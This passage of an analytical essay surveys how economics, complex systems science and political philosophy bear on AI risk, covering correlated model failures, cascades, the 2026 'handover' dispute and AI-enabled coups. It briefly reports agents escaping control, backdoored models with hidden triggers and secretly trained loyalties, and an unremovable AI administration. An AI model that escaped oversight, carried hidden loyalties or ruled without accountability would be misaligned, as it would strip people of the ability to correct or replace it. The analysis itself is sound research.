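Some economists now read the safety literature too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites a taxonomy of AI's risks to society and a philosophical paper on human disempowerment. People writing about AI risk also borrow from economists. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, includes some open questions copied from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' agenda and others generated with AI.

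### What other disciplines could copy

Brynjolfsson's instruction to suspend disbelief is the easiest part to borrow, because scholars who doubt that powerful AI is near can still say what would follow if it arrived. A historian of government could assume that AI does all of a state's clerical work, then ask what made earlier officials obey the law and whether any of it would still apply. Scholars who only reason from the technologists' premise will not notice if it is wrong, so the organisers should invite people to challenge it in a separate session.

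A publication that counts for promotion is probably just as important. Economists could present a speculative paper at the NBER, receive comments from a discussant and publish it with a university press, all within their profession. A conference of political scientists would need an equivalent, such as a special issue agreed with a leading journal before anyone writes a paper. It would also help if two or three senior scholars wrote for the issue, so that junior researchers could cite them when a hiring committee asks why they study hypothetical AI systems.

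Other fields could reuse the survey. Paying the 147 experts $100 an hour for an average of eight hours cost about $120,000, which an ordinary grant could cover. Political scientists could give the same AI scenarios to scholars of democracy and to AI experts, and ask how likely it is that a country postpones an election or that its courts lose a power they now have. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked its panel about rising authoritarianism. Such predictions need precise definitions, and political scientists have more trouble agreeing on these than economists do on a definition of GDP.

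The shared mathematics will be harder to transfer to anthropology and history. Acemoglu and Korinek can disagree by a factor of hundreds and still trace the disagreement to one or two assumptions, because both write down which tasks machines do and what happens to the remaining tasks. Anthropologists and historians seldom work that way, and forcing them to would lose much of what they know. They could still make their disagreements as easy to find by stating what they expect people to keep doing, for how long and why.

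## Bringing in complex systems scientists

Growth economists mostly model totals and averages, such as output and wages. Complex systems scientists model the connections between the parts of a system, which matter most when many parts could fail together. Their methods could help a group working on structural risk estimate how likely such failures are. But a good deal of writing about AI borrows the field's vocabulary without estimating anything.

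### Emergence, feedback, cascades and heavy tails

Emergence means that a whole system does something nobody could predict by examining its parts separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the idea to AI systems that cause harm together even though each works exactly as designed. For example, competing shops that let similar algorithms set their prices might end up overcharging customers without ever agreeing to do so. AI researchers also use the word more narrowly. As *Emergence* (2025) explains, they call an ability emergent if small language models lack it and larger ones have it.

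Feedback occurs when a system's output changes its later input. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers rely on the predictions, sale prices move towards them, and the algorithms then learn from those sales. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that feedback can also dampen a disruption, so researchers have to establish its direction and strength in each case.

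In a cascade, one failure causes others. A power cut can take down the internet, and that outage can then cause more power cuts. Kolt and colleagues describe a version in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres AI runs on.

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few rare events cause most of the damage. A popular AI trading tool might cost its users a little on most bad days but bankrupt thousands of them on a single day. Ten years without such a day would be weak evidence that the tool was safe.

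### Ten hospitals and one model

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each hospital's system has a 5% chance of failing each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Now suppose that all ten systems run on one model, which has a 1% chance each day of a flaw that disables all ten. The chance that they all fail on the same day is now about 1%, roughly 100 billion times as high.

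An inspector who tested the hospitals one at a time could miss this. If each system also fails for its own reasons about 4% of the time, its total failure rate is still 5%. The correlation between any two hospitals' failures is only 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together.

Five of the hospitals could switch to a second model with the same 1% chance of a disabling flaw. If the two models' flaws were unrelated, all ten hospitals would fail together about once in 10,000 days, although the chance of at least five failing would rise to nearly 2%. But if half the flaws in one model also affected the other, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.5%, so the second model would halve that risk instead of cutting it by 99%. Buyers therefore need to know how much the models' flaws overlap.

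### How far one failure spreads

Let *R* be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes *R* more, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

An *R* of 0.5 gives a total of 2 failures, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. If *R* is 1 or more, only the number of systems left to fail limits the expected total.

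Small changes therefore matter most when *R* is close to 1. Lowering *R* from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the expected number of failures from 100 to 10, while an equal reduction from 0.5 to 0.41 cuts it from 2 to about 1.7. Forecasts are also least reliable when *R* is close to 1, which is when the most failures are expected. If *R* is known only to lie between 0.85 and 0.95, the expected number of failures could be anywhere from about 7 to 20.

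Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If *R* is 0.99 and the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, 37% of initial failures cause no others. A few very large cascades raise the average to 100, which is one way that losses become heavy-tailed. The formula also assumes that *R* stays constant, but engineers could lower it by disconnecting systems, and a breakdown in communications could raise it by delaying repairs.

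### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have begun to measure the overlap that the hospitals need to know about. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's models are wrong less often, but when two of them are wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

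Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, the figure was around 20%. Part of that gap is reasonable, because some applicants are less qualified and a random ranking ignores this.

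Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, studied AI agents that bet on the answers to questions. They used a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Ten agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 forecasters. Adding more did not help, because the formula can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Combining two families of models raised the figure only to about 2.3.

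For AI safety researchers, the most interesting finding from Begin and colleagues is that much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a common way of training a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Developers use it to make each model safer and more helpful, but it could make a population of models more fragile. The study tested small and medium-sized models on questions designed to catch common misconceptions, so the effect may be different in the strongest models.

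*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports similar evidence from programming. In a study of twelve models and 224 problems, different models' programs often failed the same tests. Combining five of the programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

*N*<sub>eff</sub> is useful for judging how much a group gains by pooling its answers, but it is the wrong measure for the hospitals. Their correlation of 0.19 makes ten systems equivalent to 3.7 independent ones. That many independent systems would all fail together about once in 60,000 days, but the ten systems actually do so once in 100 days, because a rare flaw can disable all of them even when their average correlation is low.

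*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions these measurements. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of each. Both score 50%, so an analyst who knew only their scores would expect them to be right or wrong together half the time. They would actually be right or wrong together 82% of the time, even if they had nothing else in common. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty in real data, much of the apparent excess similarity disappeared, and some of it reversed. One of the critics, Nikhil Garg, also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues.

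But difficulty is estimated from the models' own mistakes. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects simply look hard. Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models did not seem alike when compared only with one another, but did once the sample included other companies' models.

The harm to a patient is the same whether ten systems missed a dangerous prescription because they shared a flaw or because the case was hard. Researchers studying the harm should therefore report the unadjusted rate at which systems fail together. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a second supplier can help with a shared flaw but not with a case that every model gets wrong.

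### Three proposals for regulators

Kolt and Shur-Ofry are legal scholars and Cohen is a mathematician, so their article is itself an example of joint work. It makes three proposals.

- Early and scalable intervention. Regulators should be able to act before the harm is complete, and across every organisation that uses a faulty system. Because people cannot check everything by hand, some of the oversight may have to be automated.
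- Adaptive rules. Regulators should keep collecting information and revise the rules as AI and its uses change, as environmental managers do.
- Suitable risk thresholds. Where harm could spread quickly, regulators should accept less evidence before acting. For instance, they might tighten a safety standard on the interim results of a test for dangerous capabilities.

The argument for acting early is that the cost of delay grows exponentially, while the cost of precaution grows linearly. Suppose a fault does $1 million of damage in its first month and the damage doubles every month. After six months, the fault is costing $64 million a month, while safeguards at $2 million a month would have cost $12 million in total. But if the damage halves every month, it will never total more than $2 million, and the same six months of safeguards would cost six times what they could save. The argument therefore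 works only if regulators can tell whether harm is growing or dying out, that is, whether *R* is above 1.

The downsides of precaution can also multiply. A rule that delayed a technology with compounding benefits, such as faster medical research, would do more harm each year it stayed in force. Kolt and colleagues say only that the downsides of early action are "often linear and additive", which allows for such exceptions.

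The proposal on thresholds is the least developed. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out thresholds for specific settings, and they offer no number. They also note that the EU AI Act does not specify what evidence would add a system to its high-risk list, and think this flexibility may be an advantage. That is a fair defence of adaptive rules, but inspectors cannot apply a threshold until someone defines what would cross it.

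### Who in the field works on AI risk

Complexity researchers have been readier to study AI than the catastrophes it might cause. The Santa Fe Institute held a three-day meeting, "Measuring AI in the World", after Google DeepMind asked for help evaluating models that act in the real world. Most of the leading AI companies sent representatives. Participants discussed feedback between people and algorithms, human intelligence, and what the evolution of cities and organisms might suggest about AI. A later meeting in London dealt with jobs and education. These subjects bear on structural risk, but the institute's published summary mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), co-written by the institute's president, David Krakauer, is also about what models can do.

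Kulveit's group in Prague is the clearest exception, since gradual disempowerment is a catastrophe produced entirely by interacting systems. AI safety researchers also draw on complex systems science. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the subject a chapter in a 2024 textbook on AI safety. The chapter, *Complex Systems*, treats both AI and the society around it as complex systems. In the section *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, he warns that a small system's safety does not guarantee that a larger version will be safe, and expects that making AI safe will take trial and error. Trial and error is hard to rely on if the first serious error could be irreversible, so it works better for faults that appear on a small scale first.

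A project looking for members could start with the study group behind *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI* (LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, 2024). Its 18 contributors included the ecologist Simon Levin, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the network scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad, who also spoke at the Santa Fe meeting. Together they made recommendations on power, international stability and liability, so they have already worked with people outside their own disciplines.

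### "Everything is connected"

Sceptics object that complexity science teaches people that everything is connected without helping them make decisions. In *Complex systems research as a field and its relevance to AI*, a 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called this kind of thinking "usually a trap" and asked where its successes were. Nora Ammann, a founder of the PIBBSS fellowship, replied that researchers in the field share tested mathematical tools, but admitted that its visible successes were fewer than expected. Habryka then suspected that one apparent success, an index that predicts countries' growth from their exports, was fake, but conceded that there was probably something to it after a search turned up no obvious refutation.

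Much of the writing on AI deserves the objection. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticizes the use of complexity as a "rhetorical label", then proposes a new approach to regulation without measuring any AI system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) sorts risks such as herding and tacit collusion into categories. This makes a useful checklist, but a regulator cannot use it to judge how likely any of the risks is.

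The best reply is to ask, as Ammann suggested, how much predictive power a more complicated model adds. The hospitals' choice of a second supplier passes this test because the answer depends on a number that researchers can estimate. The field's concepts vary widely in how close they come to passing it.

| Concept | What researchers can estimate for AI now | What they cannot yet estimate |
|---|---|---|
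| Correlated failure | How often models give the same wrong answer | How often products in use fail together |
| Cascades | The expected total for any given *R* | *R* itself |
| Feedback | The effect of one loop, such as house-price predictions | Which loops will dominate across an economy |
| Emergence | Whether larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack | When a new ability or group behaviour will appear |
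| Heavy-tailed losses | Very little | How large the rare losses could be |

The gap between the vocabulary of complex systems science and what researchers can predict about AI is widest for emergence. Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new AI abilities to water freezing, but physicists can say at what temperature water freezes, and nobody can say at what point an AI ability will appear. Some of the suddenness may also come from how researchers score the tests, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Steady improvement on the steps of a task can look like a sudden jump when a test counts only completed tasks. If a task takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time completes about 0.1% of tasks, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 35%.

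### Data from AI developers

Waiting for joint failures is a poor way to measure them. Even if the hospitals' shared model had a 1% chance of failing each day, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no joint failure in 300 days. For an event with a 1% chance each year, the equivalent wait is 300 years. A joint project would therefore need stress tests and detailed records, including these:

- Which products run on which model and version, and what each model shares with others. Kim and colleagues could not consistently get even the size and architecture of commercial models, and Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets consider disclosing which models their traders use.
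- Each model's answer to every test question, since average scores cannot show whether two models fail on the same cases.
- Incidents and near misses, with times, causes and the number of systems in use. If investigators can tell which failures set off others, they can estimate *R* directly. When *R* is below 1 and steady, it equals the share of all failures that another failure caused.
- How long it takes to withdraw a faulty model and switch its users to something else.

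Researchers also need to check measures of similarity between models against real failures, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues. Two models may write in the same style and still fail on different cases.

Developers hold only part of this data. A hospital knows when its prescription checks failed, but may not know which model its supplier used that day. Companies will also worry about lawsuits and competitors, and a complete map of who depends on which model would help attackers choose a target. A trusted body could hold the raw records and give vetted researchers supervised access. The Santa Fe Institute has brought most of the leading developers together to discuss measurement, so it could ask them to start with one year of incidents in one sector.

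## Bringing in political philosophers

Better incident records would help a joint project estimate how often AI systems fail, and economists could estimate what the failures cost, but neither estimate would establish whether anyone had the right to put those systems in charge or whether the people living under them can object. Harding and Kirk-Giannini admitted that a harm-based definition of AI safety has trouble with such questions. Political philosophers have worked on them for centuries, though mostly in relation to kings, parliaments and colonial governors.

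### Authority, legitimacy and domination

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) plainly defines "authority" and "legitimacy", which philosophers often use confusingly. People have authority if they have the right to exercise power, and they exercise power legitimately if they keep to the limits on how they may use it. An elected mayor who evicts a tenant without a hearing has authority but acts illegitimately. A retired judge who opens a private court has no authority, even if she follows every rule of procedure.

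Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. A social media company therefore governs when it decides which posts to remove.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) added a third idea, that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree because the master could choose to interfere at any time. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power of this kind.

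Lazar does not use Pettit's idea of domination. Nobody can remove every possibility of interference, and Lazar thinks the term combines three worries that are better kept separate: the risk of wrongful interference, inequality between people, and a community's loss of control over its own affairs.

### Why good results may not be enough

Lazar's argument against unaccountable power has roughly five steps.

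1. People with power over others can wrongfully interfere with them, rank above them and prevent them from deciding together how to live. Power is therefore in tension with liberty, equality and collective self-determination.
2. Good results can outweigh these objections, but only if no less objectionable method would achieve about as much. Even then, something regrettable remains.
3. To remove the objections, a community must limit how the powerful act, through rules, appeals and the threat of dismissal. It must also have authorised them to act.
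4. A community can enforce limits, and give or withdraw authorisation, only if its members can find out how the powerful decide and who does the deciding.
5. So power that nobody can check is objectionable even when its holder uses it well.

To support the fourth step, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger claiming to be one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. Nobody can tell the real constables from impostors, so Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the real ones authority.

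### An administration that nobody can replace

Suppose a country hands taxation, hospitals, policing and the courts to an AI administration. Ten years later, incomes have risen by half, people live four years longer and no group is worse off. But citizens cannot appeal against the administration's decisions or find out how it makes them, and no vote or court can replace it. This would be a great success in a risk assessment that counted only outcomes.

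This is domination by Pettit's definition, provided the AI counts as an agent, because only its goodwill stops it from taking away anyone's home tomorrow. Lazar's objection about liberty is weaker here, because it depends on the risk of wrongful interference and the administration may pose almost none. The objection about self-determination still applies fully, because citizens no longer decide together what to spend on hospitals or whom to treat first, however well the hospitals run. Lazar compares relying on opaque systems to living by an astrologer's advice and happening to prosper.

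The objection from equality is harder to apply to a machine. People do not feel inferior to impersonal forces such as the weather, and citizens who all live under the same software may be more equal to one another than ever. If people secretly operate the AI, those people are the citizens' superiors. If nobody operates it, the objection holds only if an AI can rank above a person, and philosophers have not agreed on whether it can.

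Some philosophers (Lazar names Richard Arneson) think that competence alone can give someone the right to rule. They could ask what people would lose if an elected government ruled instead, with the same AI as its adviser. Suppose that government sometimes wrongly overruled the AI and so achieved only three quarters of the gains, with people living three years longer instead of four. It would be hard to justify to 10 million people that each must give up a year of life to keep elections.

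Someone who cares only about outcomes can still value elections as insurance. In a simple example, the AI administration produces benefits of 100 a year and the elected government 75. Voters quickly replace a bad government, but the AI has a fixed chance each year of going wrong, after which it does no good and nobody can remove it. Over 50 years, the elected government produces 3,750. The AI produces about 4,900 on average if its annual chance of failure is 0.1%, and about 3,100 if it is 2%. The two are equal when that chance is about 1.2%, or about 0.5% if a failed AI does as much harm each year as it previously did good.

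Nobody can yet show that a superintelligent administration's failure rate would be that low, so for now both approaches recommend keeping appeals and elections. Their recommendations would differ if the risk were close to zero, because appeals and elections would then be worthless as insurance, but Lazar would still see good reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator.

Lazar's argument is also least helpful here. Its second step allows a good enough result to outweigh the objections, but Lazar does not say how good the result must be, or whether an option with three quarters of the benefit counts as an alternative. The newspaper that Kwame Nkrumah founded in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, campaigned under the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". Many people have made that choice, which is evidence of how much they value self-rule, but colonial rule did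 not offer them four more years of life.

### Philosophers and democratic theorists on AI

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, studies how platforms, search engines and chatbots shape relations between the people who use them. Lazar thinks people can exercise the power to shape these relations properly if they have justified aims, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so, and doesn't want to abolish it. The paper hardly discusses loss of control. Lazar treats a relationship between a person and a bot as one between that person and whoever designed or runs the bot, but adds in a footnote that generative AI may change this.

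Lazar has since moved closer to AI safety. MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus* describes a 2025 meeting that he led for researchers including Noam Kolt, one of the legal scholars who applied complexity science to AI regulation. The meeting's working definition of AI safety emphasised severe risks from systems with "significant autonomy from human oversight". In a paper that MINT Lab summarises, Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should not make formal democratic decisions but can help citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

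In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that because people disagree about morality, developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, not for the one true moral theory. One way to find such principles is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Gabriel and colleagues later tested this on about 2,500 people, in a game where an AI assistant helped a group harvest trees. Participants who did not know whether they would start in a good or a bad position were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst off. This research is about what an AI should aim at. It mostly assumes that developers can give the AI that aim, and leaves open who may change it later.

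Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, is more concerned with sharing power. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), which Allen wrote with Acemoglu, Crawford and four others, criticised the ambition to build autonomous machines that surpass people, partly because building them would leave decisions to a small technical elite. Allen and her co-authors preferred AI that helps people cooperate. Their argument is a reason not to build such machines, but it offers little help in controlling them once a company has built them.

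The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large and diverse groups tend to decide better than a few clever people. She has also suggested that AI could translate, moderate and summarise discussions so that millions of citizens could deliberate together. This is an attractive use for existing models. But if crowds should rule because they decide well, a superintelligence that decided better than any crowd would seem to have a stronger claim to rule. Defenders of democracy would then have to appeal to equality or self-determination instead.

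*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) takes up that possibility and finds no established literature on giving a superintelligence even a limited governing role, so it draws on older theories. Rawls required governments to justify their power with reasons that citizens can follow, which an opaque AI could not supply. Jürgen Habermas wanted laws to originate in discussion among free and equal citizens, so even an AI that explained itself perfectly could fail to meet his standard. Daniel Viehoff accepts that expertise is real but denies that it gives experts the right to rule.

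The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a series of essays on AI and democratic freedoms while Lazar was its adviser. In one, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treated loss of control to a superintelligence as speculative and relied on ordinary precautions such as limited permissions and circuit breakers. It has been harder to be confident in these precautions since OpenAI's agents escaped. Another essay, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), ranks agents by what is left for the user to do, from operating the agent to collaborating, advising, approving or only observing. Engineers can build agents to fit this scale, but it doesn't cover the people other than the user whom an agent affects.

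### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued in public about whether people should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had described a vision of success common in San Francisco called "handover", in which people live comfortably while an AI directs the future. Teslo asked what role the consent of most of humanity played in this vision, and quoted the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

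Two weeks later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that support for giving up some decisions was common inside Anthropic. The main positions were these:

- Some Anthropic employees, according to Mills's unnamed sources, think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI, called the suggestion "absurd" and described handing over governance as "a terrible idea". Amodei has a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, as Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported. AI that builds the next AI may need limits.
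- Sam Altman of OpenAI also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
- Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.
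- Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejected what Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, presents as a personal view of the industry. Ball had said in the original lecture that people in AI accept machine rule because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

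Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed about the slogans. But Amodei's stated position is very close to Altman's. Both reject rule by AI and run companies that automate more work every month.

Mills also listed earlier remarks by Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that the reply did not address them. Some of these remarks were about tasks, such as leaving safety-critical decisions to AI. But in a 2024 essay, Amodei described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That is governing by Lazar's definition, although Amodei raised it only as one possible future and added that the AI's judgments could derive from human values.

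Commentators disagreed about whether Amodei's denial was sincere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements, while Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, did not accept it. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is Teslo's impression after three weeks of living in San Francisco, not a survey result.

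Mowshowitz's more important complaint is that the companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge, and that the only way to avoid handover may be not to build superintelligence. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build it. This complaint about authority applies equally to the companies that denounce handover.

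### When a task becomes rule

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is sound, but it needs a test. Lazar offers part of one when answering an objection from medicine. Most patients would prefer a drug that works better for unknown reasons to a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar thinks this is reasonable because researchers can measure whether the drug works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing.

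Driving meets the first condition, since anyone can count crashes per mile. Jailing defendants before trial does not, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Other decisions have no agreed measure of success. A self-driving car performs a task, but a traffic system governs two neighbourhoods when it slows traffic in one so that commuters from the other get to work sooner.

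Delegated tasks can also add up to government by AI. If a council's AI drafts every planning decision and the officers sign without reading, the AI effectively sets planning policy, although no councillor voted for that. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear of a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. Rejecting AI government, as Amodei does, would not prevent this, because each step towards it could look like sensible delegation.

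### What a philosopher can deliver

Lazar argues that authorisation, like consent, has to be informed and public, and that people must be able to withdraw it. A philosopher who joined the study of the 12 councils could turn these conditions into criteria the rest of the team can check.

| What the philosopher supplies | Question | How the team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion of authority | Who had the right to make this decision? | Trace 100 decisions back to a named official |
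| Criterion of legitimacy | Does the model treat like cases alike? | Change only the applicant's surname and compare the results |
| Test of informed consent | Do residents know that AI drafts the decisions? | Survey them |
| Test of revocable consent | Could the council take the work back? | Switch the model off for a week and measure the backlog |
| Design constraint | Can someone overrule the model on appeal? | Submit known errors and count the corrections |

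Such checks can catch failures like Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. The system averaged their income over time, which misrepresents anyone with irregular earnings, and Lazar points out that this rule should not have been used at all. Checking which rule the system used and who had approved it could have exposed the problem without analysing the software's accuracy.

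For Lazar, an explanation of a model only has to let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether those in charge are acting properly, which doesn't require a full technical account. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar would have those in charge show the decision rules, that the training data are suitable, that the process is robust, and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

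### Where philosophy has failed engineers

The last of those requirements is the hardest to meet. Engineers can test whether an answer changes when they alter a detail, but they can't reliably establish why a large model makes the decisions it does. Lazar welcomed Anthropic's publication of the principles it uses to train Claude, but complained that nobody could see how Claude applied them. A design constraint that no existing method can verify may still be right, but the philosopher should tell the team that it is a research problem.

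Philosophers have also drawn attention to the wrong problems. The Moral Machine, an online experiment based on the philosophers' trolley problem, collected about 40 million answers on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Cars rarely face that choice, and engineers save more lives by making the cars brake earlier.

More often, the advice is too general to act on. "Treat like cases alike" does not settle whether two benefit claimants with the same yearly income are alike if one earns it steadily and the other in bursts. A list of values such as liberty, equality and self-determination is not enough for a council to decide what to do when an appeals process would delay urgent housing repairs by a month. An engineer could reasonably ask a philosopher to decide 20 such borderline cases before anyone writes code, and to give reasons that a colleague could apply to further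 cases.

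## Concentration of power as a shared problem

A few people could use machines to govern others, a nearer possibility than the rule by machines debated in the handover dispute. Both AI ethics and AI safety researchers have written about it at length, and two of the fullest accounts came out seven weeks apart in spring 2025. Forethought, a British research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). AI Now published *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). Both reports warn about concentration of power, a small group's growing ability to decide for others without effective checks, but they warn about different groups.

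### How companies gain power

Brennan and colleagues' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. From about 2012, researchers found that AI improved when they gave it more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already had the most of both, and they hired the researchers too.
2. Newer companies depend on the older ones for money, cloud computing and customers. Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic.
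3. The industry presents human-level AI as imminent and as a race against China. Governments respond with subsidies, energy and light regulation.
4. Employers and public agencies use the products on workers, benefit claimants and migrants, who usually cannot opt out or challenge a mistake.
5. Seven technology companies made up over 30% of the S&P 500 share index in 2025. A slump would hurt so many savers that the government has a reason to prop them up.

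The evidence includes investment records, court rulings that Google held illegal monopolies, and more than a decade of cases in which AI harmed the people it was used on. It is good evidence of who owns AI and whom AI has hurt. The forecasts have held up less well. Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon, and called the market a bubble. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row. But Brennan and colleagues' main argument does not depend on AI failing, and companies whose products work and make money will probably have more power.

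Their remedies include union organising, strict limits on the most harmful uses, breaking up large companies and ending the industry's habit of evaluating itself.

### How a small group could seize a state

Coups have always needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom can obstruct them. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do these people's work if it surpassed human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and they describe three routes to power that this would open.

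- A head of state or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone inside an AI company secretly trains loyalty to themselves into models that the army or government later adopts.
- A few people keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to get far ahead of everyone who might stop them.

Replacing officials with obedient AI makes an unlawful order less likely to be blocked. Suppose the order passes through ten officials, any of whom can block it, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. If AI that always obeys replaces eight of them, the chance falls to 36%. Developers could train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, but copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey. Human officials also influence one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues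 that soldiers in a coup mostly back the side they expect to win, so one early refusal can matter a great deal.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on scenarios and the history of ordinary coups. The route through secret loyalty has some experimental support. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, but this is far from showing that a model could help to overthrow a government.

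| | *Artificial Power* | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | Large technology companies and their owners | A head of state, a general or a few people in an AI company |
| What they control | Computing, data, jobs and policy | The state, including its armed forces |
| When | Already under way | Once AI surpasses experts in the skills a coup needs, possibly within years |
| Main evidence | Markets, court cases and past uses of AI | Scenarios, past coups and experiments on models |
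| Main remedies | Unions, antitrust action and limits on use | Audits for hidden loyalties, shared access, and several suppliers for critical state systems |

### Little borrowing in either direction

Neither account builds on the other tradition. Davidson and colleagues draw on AI safety and on political science about coups, and make little or no use of AI Now's work on corporate power. Brennan and colleagues treat existential risk as a myth that helps the industry. They argue that warnings about it make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage people to use them and feed the race with China. They thank 51 people for contributions or feedback, including Timnit Gebru and several anti-monopoly campaigners. Only one, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, worked for an organisation devoted mainly to AI safety or security.

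The two accounts nevertheless overlap in an important case. Brennan and colleagues describe the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut American federal agencies in 2025, as a power grab that used AI and efficiency as an excuse. Davidson and colleagues' first route also begins with a leader replacing public servants. An ethics researcher would probably ask who lost services, while a safety researcher would probably ask whether the remaining staff could still block an order. The same personnel records would help answer both questions.

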